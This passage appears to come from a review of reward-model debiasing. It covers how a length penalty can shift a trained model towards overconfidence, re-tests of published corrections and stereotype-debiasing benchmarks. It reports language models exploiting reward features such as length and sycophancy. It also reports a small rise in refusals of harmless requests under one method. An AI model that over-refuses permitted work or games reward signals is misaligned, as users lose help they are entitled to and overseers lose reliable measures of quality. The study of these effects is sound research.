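$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where π_ref is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. High-scoring answers become more common, but only among those the starting model might already have written. If its short answers also happen to be its confident ones, a penalty on length will make it more confident, even if the reward model is indifferent to confidence.

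Lamparth and colleagues prove their main result in a simple setting, where the reward is a weighted sum of features and the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed. Suppose the reward model gives g points per unit of length and someone removes that part of the score. It follows from the formula above that the average of any other feature φ changes by

$$\Delta_\varphi=-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},\varphi)$$

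The covariance here is the one in the starting model's own answers. If g/β is 2 and the covariance of length and confidence is −0.1, confidence rises by 0.2. The same formula applies to the true quality of the answers, which gives four possible outcomes:

| In the starting model's answers | Length unrelated to confidence | Longer answers less confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answers are worse | Quality rises, confidence stays the same | Quality rises, but so does confidence |
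| Longer answers are better | Quality falls, confidence stays the same | Quality falls and confidence rises |

Lamparth and colleagues call the top-left outcome "successful mitigation" and the bottom-right outcome "harmful bias substitution". They construct four starting models, one for each of the four outcomes, and use the same reward model, correction and test answers with all of them. Every score computed from the test answers is therefore identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. Adding more test answers or measuring more of their features doesn't help to tell the cases apart, because the missing information is about the starting model.

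Tests based on rankings also don't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the order of the answers stays the same, but training changes the language model less, as if β had doubled.

The remedy is to measure the answers that the reward produces. A tester trains the language model once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, or has the model write many answers to each prompt and keeps the one that each reward scores highest. The tester then compares the two sets of answers for quality and any other feature that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to distinguish the four outcomes, which is nearly true by definition because changes in quality and other features define those outcomes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two or more unrelated starting models.

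The impossibility proof shows that a fixed test can fail completely, but not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench, a standard fixed test, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the highest-scoring answer and 0.61 with the results of training. A fixed test is therefore informative on average, but passing it doesn't prove that a particular correction worked.

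### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues applied two existing corrections for length bias to five reward models. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. One correction, post-hoc reward calibration, estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. The other, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), finds the direction in a reward model's internal features that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes that direction.

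On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But picking the best answer only involves comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the reward models went from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. On school mathematics problems, the correlation within prompts rose from 0.076 to 0.096, this time in favour of long answers.

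The effect on quality was mixed. Lamparth and colleagues compared answers picked with and without a correction, using a length-adjusted win rate. Calibration did slightly better with two reward models, slightly worse with two and about the same with one, and every result was within two points of 50%. Removing the length direction improved the answers with four of the five reward models, but with the fifth its win rate was 46.2%, the lowest of all. Lamparth, Fein and a third colleague also worked on *One Bias After Another*, so this isn't an independent comparison. Neither test measured confidence or sycophancy, so substitution or overcorrection could explain the losses.

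### Thirty mitigations, and several biases at once

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another 12 report that the language model gave better answers, but not whether enough other features changed. The remaining 13 don't isolate or measure the effect on the quality of the model's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained model's answers. The survey therefore found missing evidence far more often than failure, and many of these methods may work well.

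According to Lamparth and colleagues, treating several biases together narrows the problem of substitution without removing it, because a correction for length, sycophancy and position (the order in which answers appear) does not cover confidence. They suggest that papers taking this approach claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". Each targeted feature also needs checking in the trained model's answers, since a correction may remove a bias from the test answers but not from those.

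Correcting two features in turn gives the same result as correcting them together if each correction subtracts a fixed multiple of one feature from the same reward. This does not hold if the corrections are non-linear, or if the second is recalculated after the first is applied. Related features are harder to treat. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A correction for length could therefore also affect sycophancy, and removing both might discard useful information they share.

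Correcting several biases at once has had mixed results, even on fixed answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) trained reward models on answers altered for length, jargon and vagueness together. The skew towards longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people, and the skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, compared with 20.9% for people. The vagueness bias also improved, and RewardBench scores fell by only about 0.9%. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), correcting several biases together reduced those for length, overlap and exclamation marks but made a paragraph bias worse. The paper suggests the interventions may have interfered with one another.

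### A method that names no bias

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a general-purpose method called Crome. Crome uses a large language model to list what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, rather than listing biases. The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects, and Crome trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

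Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Suppose one answer about volcanoes is long and the other is short. Both are useless as answers to a question about income tax, so Crome trains the reward model to score them equally. The reward model learns not to reward length by itself, or formatting, tone or anything else that differs between the two. However, it could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. The method also needs prior knowledge, since the language model has to correctly identify what makes an answer good.

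Crome isn't tuned to a particular bias, so any robustness test covers biases it wasn't tuned for. Srivastava and colleagues report that it outperformed other methods on reWordBench, which rewords test items without changing their meaning. Crome also raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

There is also some evidence from trained language models. According to Lamparth and colleagues' survey, a model trained with Crome's reward had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.4% for one trained with the ordinary reward, and wrote slightly shorter answers. When the reward model instead picked the best of several answers, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Srivastava and colleagues measured only two other behaviours in these answers, length and refusals, so they could not have detected a shift to overconfidence like the one that followed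 the length penalty.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes another general approach, finding a reward model's biases and then training against them. For all three reward models tested, this did better on two bias benchmarks than training on an equal amount of general preference data, so the extra data alone can't explain the gain. However, these benchmarks also score fixed answers.

### From gender to other stereotypes

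The evidence on transfer is more encouraging for social stereotypes. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of reducing stereotypes in language models. Its main test uses BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. In one question, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model is asked which of them is productive, although the text doesn't contain the answer. The *bias-free score* is the share of answers in which the model either goes against the stereotype or declines to choose.

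The training examples come from another dataset, StereoSet, and pair a sentence with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to write the anti-stereotypical continuation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer that continuation to the stereotypical one, without a separate reward model. The table gives bias-free scores on BBQ after training on all categories of stereotype. The last column gives scores for the untrained model when instructed to think step by step and avoid bias.

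| Model | No debiasing | SFT | DPO | Instruction only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 52.1% | 58.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 81.2% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 44.4% | 43.4% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 53.9% | 46.3% | 60.8% | 61.9% |

Xu and colleagues then trained on one category at a time and tested on all nine in BBQ. DPO worked about as well when trained on gender alone as on every category, while SFT worked best with the full set. They suggest that DPO generalises better because it learns from the contrast between two answers. They also suspect that the gender examples were higher quality and indirectly covered other stereotypes, such as those about social class.

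Training on gender thus transferred well, but even DPO on every category raised Llama's score by only six points, and almost all of the training runs on Qwen2.5 lowered its score. The scoring is also lenient because the question offers only the two people as choices. A model that picked one at random would score 50%, and one that always chose against the stereotype would score 100% without any evidence for its answers.

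In *Open-DeBias*, Rani, Singh and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains. They started from DeBERTa, a language model that chooses among given answers instead of writing its own, and left its parameters unchanged. For each of five BBQ categories (age, disability, gender, religion and social class), they trained an *adapter*, a small added module, on 500 examples. They also trained a layer to combine the adapters. Together, the examples made up about 4% of the available training data.

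In these questions, "unknown" is one of the choices, and it is the right answer whenever the text doesn't settle the matter. For such questions, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+0.1\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p_{\text{others}}\big)$$

The first term rewards the answer "unknown". The second pushes the probabilities of the other choices, p_others, towards the uniform distribution 𝒰, so that the model doesn't favour either person.

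On questions without enough information to answer, accuracy averaged 98.6% for the five trained categories and 96.5% for the four unseen ones (nationality, physical appearance, race and sexual orientation). An earlier debiasing method, BMBI, averaged 47.5% on the same four. When the text did contain the answer, the model with adapters still got 91% to 99% right in the unseen categories, so it hadn't just learned to answer "unknown" every time.

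Rani and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own dataset, OpenBiasBench, which a language model generated from photo captions. They trained on 300 examples each of age, gender, geography, size and weather bias. Accuracy averaged 89% on eight unseen categories that they highlight, compared with 59% for the same model without adapters.

Accuracy on mealtimes, one of those eight categories, rose from 38% to 87%. The examples about age and weather probably taught the model a general rule for this kind of question, which is to choose "unknown" if the text doesn't give the answer. They are unlikely to have removed a prejudice about mealtimes.

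Tests in other formats support this. CrowS-Pairs measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and a score of 50 means no preference for or against stereotypes. Across nine categories, DeBERTa's average distance from 50 fell only from 13.6 to 10.2. For RoBERTa, a similar model, it fell from 17.6 to 9.8, but in six categories the score went from above 50 to below it. On StereoSet, RoBERTa's stereotype score barely changed, from 56 to 55.

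### Shared behaviour and competing features

The stereotype benchmarks reward the same behaviour in every category. A model that learns not to guess about a person's gender can also avoid guessing about nationality, because the question has the same form and "unknown" is again the right answer. Length and confidence have no such behaviour in common. Learning to write less doesn't teach a model when to be unsure, and a penalty on length discourages hedging because hedging makes answers longer.

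The training also differed. Rani and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each example, and DPO in *BiasFreeBench* used fixed pairs of continuations. In the length experiment, the model wrote its own answers and kept adjusting them to raise a score that several features could affect. When the penalty lowered the score for long answers, confidence could still raise it. Either difference could explain why the results diverge, and none of these experiments varies one while holding the other constant.

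The two kinds of study also looked for different things. Xu and colleagues checked general ability after DPO and found only small changes. But neither stereotype study reports whether the debiased models became more confident or wrote longer answers, so either could have missed the kind of substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.
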